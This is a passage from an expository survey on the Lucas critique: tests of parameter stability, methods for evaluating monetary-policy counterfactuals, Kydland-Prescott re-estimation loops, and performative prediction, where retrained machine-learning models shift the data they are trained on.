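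Some of the changes that Rudebusch calls modest could still matter to a central bank. In his very forward-looking model, the weights on past inflation add up to 0.90 under one rule and 0.72 under another. If nothing else responded, a one-point shock to inflation would add a total of 10 points to quarterly inflation figures under the first rule and 3.6 under the second, counting the shock itself. Rudebusch also left out changes in average inflation, which he acknowledged would be an obvious effect of the kind Lucas described. Because his method required a stable economy, he raised the estimated response of interest rates to inflation in two of the early rules from about 0.8 to 1.1.

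Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argued that this adjustment removed the most important part of the change. If a central bank raises interest rates by less than the rise in inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms as inflation goes up. In their model, this allows expectations of higher inflation to fulfil themselves, and it makes inflation more variable and more persistent. A switch to a stronger response then reduces the size of the unexplained movements in inflation and output, as well as changing the coefficients. The usual break test assumes that these movements are equally large before and after, and it loses power when they are not. Correcting for this made a considerable difference:

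| Simulated change of rule | Break detected in output equation | Break detected in inflation equation |
|---|---|---|
| Rudebusch, usual test | 6–16% | 4–13% |
| Lubik and Surico, usual test | 3% | 9% |
| Lubik and Surico, corrected test | 17% | 45% |
| Lubik and Surico, corrected test, about twice as much data | 12% | 78% |

Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. The usual test showed no break in output or inflation, but the corrected test showed breaks in both. They dated the change in the policy rule to 1980, the break in inflation to 1981 and the break in output to 1983. This is the order one would expect if behaviour followed policy, though smaller shocks could also have calmed the economy in those years. When they simulated smaller shocks with no change of policy, inflation became less variable but no less persistent, whereas in the real data its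 persistence also fell. This favours policy as an explanation, though they acknowledge that the result depends on their model.

The stable Phillips curves of the early 1980s therefore deserve less weight than the Keynesians gave them, especially since those tests had only a few years of data from after the policy change. The evidence that policy shifted the output equations is still weak. Even with twice the data, the corrected test would detect such a shift only about one time in eight, so economists can't infer much from whether it finds one.

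### Do structural parameters stay fixed?

The models that economists built from individual choices in response to Lucas can be tested in the same way. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, compared such models with a backward-looking one on American data from 1966 to 1997. They first confirmed that policy had changed by showing that the errors of a policy rule estimated on data up to late 1979 more than doubled in size afterwards. They then let each model's inflation and output equations change at dates when the Federal Reserve had changed its procedures or its chairman.

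The tests did not reject stability for the backward-looking model at any of these dates. They did reject it for the simplest forward-looking model, where the probability of such a large difference arising by chance was below one in ten million. A version with more persistent shocks also failed, though less decisively.

The simplest model was a weak example of its kind. Its predictions of inflation moved in the opposite direction to actual inflation even in the years used to estimate it, and its instability came entirely from shifts in the average levels of inflation and output. Estrella and Fuhrer also rejected the stability of the backward-looking model when they searched for a break at an unknown date instead of specifying one. Still, their results establish that building a model from individual choices doesn't guarantee that its parameters are structural.

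In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2007), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez estimated a model of the American economy whose parameters could drift over time. They found that how often firms reset prices and households reset wages moved with inflation. Standard models treat this frequency as fixed, but a firm has more reason to revise its prices when inflation is high, so the frequency is partly a response to policy.

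Estimated parameters can also change when no individual's tastes have changed. Yongsung Chang, Sun-Bin Kim and Frank Schorfheide simulated an economy with many different households under several tax regimes, then fitted a standard model with a single representative household. The model's estimated taste and technology parameters changed with the tax regime because a new tax alters which households work and save. The resulting errors in predicting policy effects were large compared with the model's estimated margin of uncertainty.

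Model estimates can also drift for reasons unrelated to policy. Economics One's *The Incredible Shifting Model* (2015) describes how Robert Tetlow compared 64 successive versions of the Federal Reserve's main model. The estimate of how much unemployment was needed to lower inflation shifted enormously, but the model's equations had also changed between versions. A controller who relied on any one estimate would have been exposed to the error whatever its cause.

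### Inattention and slow learning

People can anticipate a new policy only if they have noticed it. Edmond Malinvaud, a French economist who doubted that Lucas's argument applied widely in practice, thought people would take a policy change into account only when it affected them directly.

Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and colleagues tested this in *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations* (2020). In August 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that it would let inflation run above its target for a time after periods below it, the kind of rule change Lucas had in mind. In a daily survey of American households, the share who had heard news about monetary policy rose very slightly and fell back within days. Those who had heard the news were no better than others at identifying the new strategy. Even when the researchers explained the strategy to a random group, that group's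 expectations changed no differently from those of people told about ordinary inflation targeting.

Marcellino and Salmon's example shows how much this can matter. If a share a of people have noticed that only 0.2 of today's policy now carries over to the next period, and the rest still expect 0.8, the estimated effect of policy is

θ = 0.5 × [0.2a + 0.8(1 − a)] = 0.4 − 0.3a.

If a tenth of the people who are still unaware learn of the change each quarter, θ is 0.37 after one quarter, about 0.30 after a year and 0.14 after five years. An economist who tests the equation after a year could easily miss the fall in θ. If a controller still relies on 0.4 after five years, it will overestimate the effect of policy almost threefold.

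How quickly people learn depends partly on what they stand to lose. Near the best decision, the loss from a mistake grows roughly with the square of its size, so someone who ignores a policy change half as large loses only about a quarter as much. If following policy takes effort, ignoring small changes can therefore be the best choice. *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know* (2025), by Michael Weber, Bernardo Candia and colleagues, reports experiments in several countries that support this idea. As inflation rose after the pandemic, households and firms responded less to information about inflation that researchers gave them, because they were already paying more attention to the news. An equation that held through several small policy changes may therefore fail after a large one.

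### Which changes are large enough to matter?

If a central bank changes how strongly it reacts but stays within the range it has tried before, backward-looking equations for output probably remain usable for a few years. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha call interventions "modest" when they are too small to alter people's behaviour noticeably. The inflation equation is less reliable, particularly if the central bank moves from tolerating inflation to resisting it, or changes the average inflation rate it will accept. Equations for bond yields are the least reliable, because traders follow central banks closely. Rudebusch warned against using backward-looking models to judge rules outside past experience.

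These results offer little reassurance about the investment tax credit. In Lucas's example, a 10% credit that lasts one year cuts the cost of using a machine for a year by more than 40%. A firm therefore has much to gain from keeping track of the credit, and its accountant can calculate the gain without understanding any other government policy. Few households gain as much from knowing how the Federal Reserve weighs inflation against unemployment.

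How long a change must last before people anticipate it depends on how they find out about it. If they have to infer a new rule from the controller's actions, and a tenth of those still unaware work it out each quarter, it takes more than a year and a half for half of them to learn it, so most people will not have anticipated a policy that is reversed within a year. But a tax credit with a published expiry date can change behaviour within weeks.

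## Can a new policy be evaluated before it is tried?

Tests of parameter stability can show whether an equation still holds under a new policy, but only after the policy has taken effect. A central bank considering a new rule wants to know its effects beforehand. To predict them, economists can build a model from people's preferences and technology and recompute behaviour under the new rule. They can instead limit the analysis to policy changes too small for people to notice. Or they can combine the measured effects of past policy surprises to imitate the new rule.

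### Recomputing behaviour in a model

In the "Lucas program", named by Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans, an economist first estimates how the economy responds to a *policy shock*, a surprise departure from the current rule. She then builds a model of households and firms that reproduces this response, and solves it again under a different rule. The households in the model know the new rule, so their behaviour changes with it. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, accept that this deals with the Lucas critique, but object that it makes the answer depend on one model, which may be wrong.

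A model can reproduce the measured response to a policy surprise and still be wrong about a new rule. Suppose that output depends on today's interest rate and the rate that people expect next year. A surprise that raises only today's rate lets us measure only the first effect, so models that disagree about the second can fit the evidence equally well. These models can still make different predictions about a new rule, because it changes both rates.

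Some other errors in the model matter less than critics have feared. In 2009 V. V. Chari, Patrick Kehoe and Ellen McGrattan objected that the shocks driving these models were "dubiously structural", meaning that nobody could say what real events they stood for. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, reply with an analogy. To predict how the price of a good responds to a given change in the quantity demanded, an economist needs the slope of the supply curve, but not the slope of the demand curve or the history of shocks to either. Similarly, a linear model can correctly predict outcomes under a new monetary rule if it forecasts well under the old rule and captures the effects of interest rates correctly, even if every shock is mislabeled. The economist still has to find out how interest rates, including expected future rates, affect the economy.

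### Interventions too small to notice

Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed a method in 1995 that needs no model of households. Suppose an economist wants to know how an oil shock would have affected the economy if the central bank had not reacted to it. She needs estimates of the effects of an oil shock under the existing rule and the effects of a surprise change in the interest rate.

Suppose the central bank normally responds to an oil shock by raising its rate by 0.5 points this quarter and keeping it 0.25 points higher next quarter. The economist adds a surprise cut of 0.5 points to cancel the first rise. If such a cut normally leaves the rate 0.3 points lower a quarter later, next quarter's rate would be 0.05 points too low, so she adds a surprise rise of 0.05 points then. She does the same for every later quarter. Her estimate is the sum of the effects of the oil shock and all the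 surprises.

The calculation adds up the behaviour of people who never learn that the policy has changed. Wolf explains in *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals* that at each date they expect the central bank to return to its old rule in the next period, and each time it surprises them again. If the central bank really had adopted a policy of ignoring oil shocks, people would have come to expect it and might have behaved differently from the start.

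Leeper and Zha argued in 2003 that the method is still safe for modest interventions, because people would take a long time to learn that policy had changed. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, accept this when the surprises are small and the horizon is short. The horizon matters because small surprises in the same direction add up. If surprises are normally distributed and independent, one that is at least a standard deviation above zero occurs about one quarter in six. But eight consecutive surprises average that much only about one time in 400, so a policy that looks ordinary in each quarter can still be conspicuous after two years.

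This makes the method useful for a central bank that wants to know what happens if it keeps its rate a little higher until the summer, but much less useful for evaluating a permanently stronger response to inflation.

### Policy changes that people already expect

Sims, in 1982, and Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon, in 1984, objected that Lucas compared policy rules as if each would last forever, so that a change of rule was something people had never thought possible. But people with rational expectations will already have allowed for the chance that the rule changes.

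In Marcellino and Salmon's example, the estimated effect of policy was 0.5 times the share of today's policy that people expect to carry over to the next period. That share was 0.8 under one rule and 0.2 under the other, so an economist who treats both rules as permanent would predict that a switch from the first to the second reduces the estimated effect from 0.4 to 0.1. Now suppose everyone knows that in each period there is a 10% chance of a switch to the other rule. Under the first rule, people expect a carry-over of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the estimated effect is 0.37. After a switch, it is 0.13. If the chance of a switch were 50%, people would expect a carry-over of 0.5 under either rule, and the estimated effect would stay at 0.25.

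So when rules change often, old equations can remain valid through changes that would otherwise have invalidated them. Sims concluded that most real policy decisions are routine changes of this kind, which ordinary forecasting models can evaluate. But with a 10% chance of a switch, the old equation is still wrong by a factor of almost three. The objection is a stronger argument against the idea that a rule has a single correct predicted effect, because the effect depends on how long people expect the rule to last. A government can't settle that expectation by announcing that the rule is permanent.

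### Making the new rule hold in expectation

McKay and Wolf keep the idea of imitating a rule with surprises, but all their surprises happen today. An economy that lasts one period is enough to show the principle:

output = −rate,
inflation = 0.5 × output + 1,
rate = 1.5 × inflation + surprise.

The 1 in the second line is a shock that pushes up prices. Without a policy surprise, inflation is 0.571 and the rate is 0.857. With a surprise of 0.25, inflation is 0.5 and the rate is 1.0. The rule "rate = 2 × inflation" would have produced the same values without a surprise, because households and firms in this economy respond to the rate in the same way whether it is high because of the rule or because of a surprise.

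An economist can find the 0.25 without knowing any of the three equations. From past data she would estimate that a surprise of 1 raises the rate by 0.571 and lowers inflation by 0.286. She then looks for the surprise s at which the new rule holds:

0.857 + 0.571s = 2 × (0.571 − 0.286s),

which gives s = 0.25.

With more than one period, she also has to get people's expectations right. Suppose the price shock lasts for two periods, and output now falls by one for each point on the current rate and by one for each point people expect on next period's rate. The second period works as before. The table compares the two ways of imitating the new rule with the rule itself.

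| | Inflation now | Rate now | Inflation next period | Rate next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule (1.5) | 0.327 | 0.490 | 0.571 | 0.857 |
| New rule (2), known from the start | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| A new surprise in each period | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Both surprises today | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

In the third row, the method of Sims and Zha makes the new rule hold in both periods, but people in the first period still expect a rate of 0.857 in the second. The method therefore captures only a little over half of the new rule's effect on current inflation. In the last row, the central bank unexpectedly raises its current rate by 0.125 and announces at the same time that next period's rate will be 0.25 higher than the old rule implies. People now expect a rate of 1.0, and the result is exact.

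The economist can do this only if she has measured how people respond to news about next period's rate as well as to a surprise in the current rate. With twenty periods, she would in general need twenty surprises, each with a different effect on the expected path of the rate. McKay and Wolf prove that these measurements are enough for a wide class of models. She doesn't need to know the old rule, because the calculation uses only the paths of the interest rate and their effects.

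### Which models satisfy the assumptions?

The proof assumes that private behaviour is *linear*, meaning that doubling a surprise doubles its effect, a cut has the opposite effect to a rise, and these effects don't depend on the state of the economy. Under this assumption, economists can compare rules for responding to booms and recessions. But McKay and Wolf think their method is unlikely to work for a new inflation target, because it changes the averages around which the economy fluctuates. The policy rule itself need not be linear, so a lower limit on interest rates causes no particular difficulty.

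The proof also assumes that policy affects people only through the path of the interest rate they expect. Most models economists use to study monetary policy satisfy this assumption, including models with many different households and some in which people pay little attention to the distant future.

The assumption fails when people use what they observe to infer something they can't see, as producers do in Lucas's own model of inflation and output. In that model, erratic policy weakened the effect of surprise inflation because it changed what producers could infer from a price. No combination of surprises measured under the steadier policy would show this weakening.

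Lucas's investment tax credit, however, satisfies both assumptions. For the machine that costs 100, a surprise 10% credit today lowers the cost of a year's use by 11.4, and news that a 10% credit is certain next year raises it by 8.5. These two effects are enough to calculate every entry in Lucas's example, but the effect of the surprise credit alone is not. For example, if there is no credit today and firms see a one-in-five chance of one next year, a year's use costs 29 + 0.2 × 8.5 = 30.7.

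Even in a model that satisfies both assumptions, the calculation assumes that people understand the new rule at once and expect it to last. The objection of Sims and of Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon therefore applies here, as does the evidence that American households barely noticed the Federal Reserve's new strategy in 2020.

### What two measured surprises can show

Nobody has measured twenty different monetary surprises, so McKay and Wolf used two well-known series. The surprises in Christina Romer and David Romer's series move interest rates only briefly, while those in Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi's move them more gradually. Two surprises usually can't make a rule hold exactly at every date, so McKay and Wolf choose the combination that comes closest by least squares.

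They asked how the American economy would have responded under several monetary rules to news that changes the expected price of investment goods and depresses output. The central bank actually cut interest rates, but not by enough to keep output at its normal level. Targeting output alone would have meant much larger cuts and stabilised output after about two quarters, but inflation would have been persistently higher. A rule like the one John Taylor proposed, which responds strongly to both inflation and output, would have meant smaller cuts. The policy that minimised a weighted sum of squared deviations in output and average inflation was very close to the actual policy, at least among the paths that the two surprises could produce.

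The method failed for a rule that holds the interest rate constant. In the best available approximation, the rate still fell considerably, especially in the first quarters. The economist can detect this kind of failure by comparing the path of the rate with what the rule prescribes, but the comparison would not show her that one of the two assumptions is false. The method worked well for the other rules partly because the shock to investment was short-lived, so policy had to respond only briefly.

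### When economists still need a structural model

Caravello and colleagues re-examined the evidence on monetary surprises and were less optimistic about its range. They found that nearly all the available series, including Gertler and Karadi's, mainly show the effects of fairly short-lived interest rate changes. Even the surprises that other researchers had isolated as news about future policy involved rate changes that lasted only a little longer. They therefore use measured effects where these exist, and use a model only to extend them to rate changes that come later or last longer.

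Four models were fitted to the same measured responses to see how much the choice of model matters. Two had a single representative household, and two had many households with different incomes and limited ability to borrow. In one model of each pair, the firms and unions that set prices and wages give an event s quarters ahead only 0.65^s of its proper weight, which is about 18% for an event a year away and 0.1% for one four years away.

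All four models fitted the evidence about equally well. Caravello and colleagues then simulated the announcement of an interest rate change four years ahead. Its effect on output and inflation depended heavily on discounting but little on the number of households. The measured responses contained almost no information about the strength of discounting, so the researchers had to choose the figure of 0.65 themselves.

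Whether this ignorance matters depends on the question. They considered a central bank that gives equal weight to inflation, the gap between output and its normal level, and abrupt changes in the interest rate. If the Federal Reserve had followed this policy from 1960 to 2019, the volatility of output would have fallen from 3.05 to between 1.54 and 1.80, depending on the model. Using the measured effects alone, they estimated 2.15. They also applied the policy to the Great Recession, starting in the last quarter of 2008 and assuming that interest rates could go far below zero. The policy would have cut rates to about −5%, and the measured effects alone gave broadly similar results. In both cases most of the benefit came from moving interest rates in the near term, where the evidence is good.

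The estimated effect of policy on the inflation that followed the pandemic depended on the model. Forecasts made in the second quarter of 2021 implied that high inflation would last, so policy years ahead mattered a great deal. In the models without discounting, the central bank could lower inflation at once by promising tighter policy later, even while setting a lower interest rate in the meantime. With discounting, that promise had little effect. The central bank had to raise rates faster than forecast, which lowered inflation only slightly and reduced output somewhat. The measured effects alone were consistent with a result between these two.

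Models that fit the same evidence thus implied opposite interest-rate policies in 2021. Choosing between them requires evidence on how price-setters respond to news about distant policy. Until economists have that evidence, a central bank should be wary of any plan that relies on such news.

### Choosing a policy from uncertain estimates

Even where the right surprises exist, economists know their effects only approximately. William Brainard pointed out in 1967 that when certainty equivalence holds, random shocks don't change the best action, but uncertainty about the action's effect does. Suppose inflation is one point too high, and a one-point rise in the interest rate is estimated to lower it by 0.5, with a standard error of 0.5. A controller who treats the estimate as exact will raise the rate by two points. The expected squared gap between inflation and its target is then 1, the same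 as if the controller had done nothing. Raising the rate by one point reduces it to 0.5.

Kitagawa and Martinalli apply this reasoning to whole interest-rate paths. They compare a *plug-in* policy, which is best if the estimates are exactly right, with a *Bayes* policy, which minimises the average loss over all the values that are plausible given the data. In their example, the Federal Reserve chooses an eight-quarter path at the start of 2006 to keep inflation at 2% and output at its normal level.

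Assuming that the central bank would surprise people every quarter, the plug-in policy raised the rate from about 4% to 15.2% in the second quarter, lowered it, and then raised it again to 16.2% in the seventh. The Bayes path was smoother and more moderate. Its expected loss was 55.3, against 66.2 for the plug-in path and 67.9 for the path the Federal Reserve actually followed. The modest-intervention argument can't justify either calculated path, because both required large surprises quarter after quarter and people would probably have stopped being surprised.

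Kitagawa and Martinalli also considered an interest-rate path that the central bank announces in advance and implements through three measured surprises, all in the first quarter. The Bayes policy again set rates higher than the actual ones, but the plug-in policy now set them below 3% from the fourth quarter on. Expected losses were 68.6 for the Bayes path, 179.5 for the plug-in path and 150.2 for the actual path. On average, the Bayes path did slightly worse than the actual path at keeping inflation and output on target, but its results were much less uncertain. One of the surprises was so hard to measure that they discarded the estimates in which it hardly moved interest rates, so the exact figures may be somewhat unreliable.

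In simulations based on the same data, the Bayes policy had a lower expected loss than the plug-in policy in more than 99.9% of cases with repeated surprises and in 95.1% of cases with an announced path. The plug-in policy's median excess over the lowest achievable loss was about eight times the Bayes policy's with repeated surprises and three times with an announced path. A simpler correction, which moves the plug-in path part of the way back towards leaving the rate unchanged, also lowered the expected loss in most cases, but by much less.

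The advantage of the Bayes policy depends on the central bank's other goals. Kitagawa and Martinalli added a penalty for abrupt changes in the interest rate, large enough to make the Bayes path as smooth as the actual one. The Bayes and plug-in paths with repeated surprises then became nearly identical, though both still lay above the rates the Federal Reserve had set.

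## Does it help to re-estimate and re-optimise after every change?

A controller that can't predict how people will respond to a new rule could adopt it anyway and correct its mistakes afterwards. It would estimate how people behave, choose the best rule for that behaviour, wait while people adjust, and estimate again. If the corrections shrink each time, the controller ends up with a rule that needs no further correction, but that rule can be worse than the one it started with.

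Kydland and Prescott simulated this loop with an investment tax credit. They thought it described actual practice, since econometricians kept revising their models and being surprised that the economy had changed. In the simulations, new capital takes two periods to become productive, so firms' investment depends on the credit they expect later. The government tries to keep output and investment near their targets, avoid abrupt price changes and use the credit sparingly. The targets are the average levels of output and investment with no credit, so a government that did nothing would hit them on average.

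In each round, firms learn the new rule completely, and the government then learns how they invest under it. The government's only mistake is to assume that firms will invest the same way after the next rule change.

In most cases the rules converged. In one example, the first two rounds made the economy steadier and moved it closer to what the government wanted. Performance declined after the third round, and the final rule was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. The difference was roughly equivalent to the variables being 10% off target on average. In another example, each new rule changed firms' behaviour more than the last, and the economy fluctuated more with every round.

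Whenever the loop converged, Kydland and Prescott could find a simple feedback rule that did better, usually by a wide margin. The government would not discover such a rule by repeating the loop, because it always compares rules as if firms' behaviour were fixed. Kydland and Prescott described only two examples in detail, so the simulations show that the loop can fail but not how often it would in a real economy.

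Chatelain and Ralf object that the failure comes from a biased estimate and has nothing to do with rational expectations or time inconsistency. In their one-equation version, nobody forecasts anything. The controller measures how much of a gap carries over to the next period while its own rule is reducing that amount, and it mistakes the result for the carry-over without any policy. Suppose that 0.9 of a gap carries over if the controller does nothing, and that it adopts the rule u = −0.9x, which cancels all of it. When it re-estimates, it finds no carry-over, concludes that no policy is needed and stops acting. The next estimate is 0.9 again, so it returns to the first rule, and it alternates forever between the best policy and none.

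This is a real mistake, and a better estimate would fix it. The mistake in Kydland and Prescott's simulations is different, because their estimate is correct for the rule in force and fails only when the rule changes, as Lucas had warned. The one-equation version also doesn't explain the growing swings. Its controller never estimates that more than 0.9 of a gap carries over, so it never overcorrects, and gaps never last longer than they would without any policy. Chatelain and Ralf have to assume that the bias grows to get instability. They are right, though, that the loop can go wrong even when nobody looks ahead.

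### Retraining a predictive model

Companies often retrain their predictive models on recent data because the old models have become less accurate. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the models may have changed the data. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers choose that road and fill it. Perdomo and colleagues call predictions that influence their own targets *performative*.

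Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a data point z. Each round of retraining picks the θ with the lowest average loss on data from the previous model. There are two different goals a controller might have:

- A *stable point* is a θ that has the lowest average loss on the data it produces itself. Retraining gives the same θ back.
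- An *optimal point* is a θ with the lowest average loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

The optimal point is the one the leader would choose in a leader-follower game. Kydland and Prescott's loop settled on a rule that corresponds to a stable point, but they found better rules, so it wasn't optimal.

Suppose a central bank publishes an inflation forecast of θ percent. Firms take the forecast into account when they set prices, so inflation averages 1 + 0.5θ. The bank's loss is half the squared forecast error plus 0.2 times inflation. We leave out random shocks because they add the same amount to every loss. When the bank retrains, it treats inflation as unaffected by its forecast, so it publishes the average inflation that followed its last forecast. The table shows its forecasts for this case and for a stronger response by firms, in which inflation averages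 1 + 1.2θ.

| Response to the forecast | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 |

With the weaker response, the forecasts settle at 2. Inflation is then also 2, so the forecast is right on average and the loss is 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. If the bank allows for its own influence, its loss is

½(1 − 0.5θ)² + 0.2(1 + 0.5θ),

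which is lowest at θ = 1.6. Inflation is then 1.8, and the loss is 0.02 + 0.36 = 0.38. The bank does better by publishing a forecast that it knows is slightly too low, because a low forecast holds down inflation. This works only as long as firms take the forecast at face value. If they noticed that it was always 0.2 too low and corrected for it, inflation would no longer be 1 + 0.5θ.

### When does retraining converge?

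Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

εβ/γ < 1.

Here the *sensitivity* ε is the most the data can move when θ changes by one unit. The *smoothness* β is the most the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, and the *curvature* γ is the least that slope changes when θ changes by one unit. If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε, so the slope of the loss differs by at most εβ. This moves the best θ by at most εβ/γ, so each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

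In the forecasting example, β and γ are both 1, so the ratio equals the response. With a response of 0.5, the distance to the stable point halves every round. With a response of 1.2, a stable point still exists at −5, but retraining moves away from it. A bank that starts at 0 is 5 points away, then 6 after one round and 7.2 after two.

If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to converge even when the outcome responds only weakly to the forecast. Suppose the forecast must lie between −1 and 1, the outcome is a tiny fraction of the forecast, and the loss is the forecast times the outcome. After any positive forecast, the forecast that minimises the loss on the resulting data is −1, and after any negative forecast it is 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small the fraction.

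The condition guarantees convergence, but retraining can also converge without it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring with data on 18,357 people, who could alter three of their ten characteristics. Retraining converged within a few rounds when people changed these characteristics only a little, and diverged when they changed them a lot. A slower version, which adjusts the model by one small step per round, also converged when people changed little, even though none of the simulations met the theoretical condition for its convergence.

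A controller can force convergence by adding a penalty that increases the curvature of its loss, but this also changes the solution. If the bank with the response of 1.2 adds 0.25θ² to its loss, its forecasts settle at 3.33 while inflation settles at 5.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the ratio is above 1, finding a stable point by any method is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Computer scientists think that no efficient algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in all games. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model. However, it describes the worst case for models with many parameters. In the forecasting example, anyone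 who knows the response can find the stable point by solving θ = 1 + 1.2θ.

Sometimes no stable point exists. Suppose an outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 0.5 and 0 if it is higher. With retraining, the forecast then alternates between 0 and 1. Jumps like this can occur wherever an institution acts on a cutoff, such as when a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level.

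Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, showed that a controller can avoid both difficulties by choosing at random among several models. Their method uses a *no-regret* algorithm, which over many rounds does almost as well as the best single model would have done on the same data, even if the data depend on the algorithm's choices. If the controller keeps all the models the algorithm produced and picks one at random each time, no single model would do noticeably better on the resulting data. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond. Perdomo had proved a similar result in 2025 for yes-or-no outcomes, assuming that a model's predictions change the outcomes but not the model's inputs.

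One such algorithm retrains on all past data instead of only the latest. In the cutoff example, a controller that starts with a forecast of 0 then publishes 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, approaching 0.5, which is also the optimal point. Using all past data also helps if people respond strongly in the opposite direction to the forecast. If the outcome is 1 − 1.2θ, forecasts swing more and more widely under ordinary retraining, but settle at about 0.45 when the controller averages over past data.

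But stability is a weak guarantee. Suppose the bank facing the response of 1.2 may publish any forecast from 0 to 10. Retraining, with or without averaging, ends at 10. Inflation is then 13, and no permitted forecast does better than 10 on those data, so the forecast is stable. The loss is 7.1, whereas a forecast of 0 would have produced inflation of 1 and a loss of 0.7. Farina and Perdomo's theorem applies to this bank but would not reveal the problem.

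*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method for reaching stability with as few deployed models as possible, but leaves open how much data this requires. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies ranges meant to contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Whether a controller can guarantee this probability after repeated retraining depends on the same ratio that determines whether retraining converges. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), Moritz Hardt considers data that depend on earlier models as well as the current one. If the data's response can be separated in a particular way into a part that depends on the model and a part that doesn't, retraining converges to the stable signals in the data.

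### How far is the stable point from the optimal one?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance d between any stable point and any optimal point is at most

2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. To see why, imagine moving from the stable point to the optimal one. If the data stayed the same, the loss would rise by at least γd²/2, because the stable point is the best model for its own data. The shift in the data can lower the loss by at most Lεd. The optimal point can't be worse overall, so γd²/2 is at most Lεd, which gives the bound.

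If the central bank with the response of 0.5 considers only forecasts between 1.5 and 2.5, L and the bound are both 0.95, while the actual distance is 0.4. Retraining may therefore be good enough when people respond weakly, but the bound allows a large gap when they respond strongly.

A gap can arise even if the controller cares only about accuracy. Suppose half of a lender's applicants would normally repay with probability 70% and the other half with probability 30%. Applicants who are predicted to be more likely to repay get lower interest rates, so for each point by which a prediction differs from 50%, the true probability moves 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable predictions are 75% and 25%, which match the true probabilities they produce. But predicting 83% and 17% lowers the lender's average squared error from 0.1875 to 0.1833. The true probabilities are then about 77% and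 23%, so the predictions are exaggerated, but applicants have become more predictable. The weaker group has also become more likely to default.

*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), distinguishes *learning*, which means fitting the data as they are, from *steering*, which means pushing people towards behaviour that lowers the controller's loss. Retraining involves only learning, whereas a controller that aims at the optimal point also steers. That point is optimal only in the sense that it minimises the controller's loss, so whether it is good for the people being steered depends on what the loss includes.

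The survey traces the subject back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast would change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1 and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, the graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. In machine learning terms, they proved that a stable point exists.

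Hardt and Mendler-Dünner see three differences between this work and performative prediction. The economists studied one forecast for the whole economy, whereas a machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person that changes what that person does. Only the outcome responds to the forecast in the economists' work, but in performative prediction people can also change the information the model uses, as loan applicants do when they open more accounts. The economists also assumed that a forecaster who kept the forecast private could get it exactly right. A machine learning model has a limited form and usually can't fit everyone, so a stable model need not have the lowest loss.

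This last difference explains only part of the gap between stable and optimal points. The central bank example has just one forecast, which is exactly right on average at the stable point. There is still a gap in that example because the bank also cares about inflation itself.

### Estimating the response itself

To find the optimal model, a controller has to learn how the data change with the model. Retraining doesn't require this. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is also much easier to verify than optimality. The controller can verify stability by checking whether its model is the best one for the data it already has, but to verify optimality it would have to know what data every other model would produce.

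The most cautious method is to try small variations of the current model and move in whichever direction lowers the loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a proof by John Miller and colleagues that the loss has a single lowest point if the sensitivity is less than half the level at which retraining may stop converging and the data shift in a suitably regular way. Without such conditions, this search can get stuck. Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which retraining converges but the loss, once it includes the shift in the data, forms a hill instead of a valley. The search then ends at whichever edge of the permitted range it reaches.

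Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues developed a method that searches the whole range. After using one model, the controller can calculate what loss any other model would have had on the same data. The other model's true loss can differ from this figure by at most Lε times the distance between the two models, so the controller can rule out some bad models without trying them. However, the method can need many trials. In the worst case, the average excess loss after T trials shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the number of parameters. To halve it, the controller needs 8 times as many trials with one parameter and 4,096 times as many with ten.

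The controller can use far fewer trials if it assumes a form for the response. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), the first method for finding the optimal point estimated the response and then optimised as if the estimate were exact. In the method of Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic (2024), the controller deliberately explores by using a range of models. It then fits an equation for the response from the resulting data and computes the best model from that equation.

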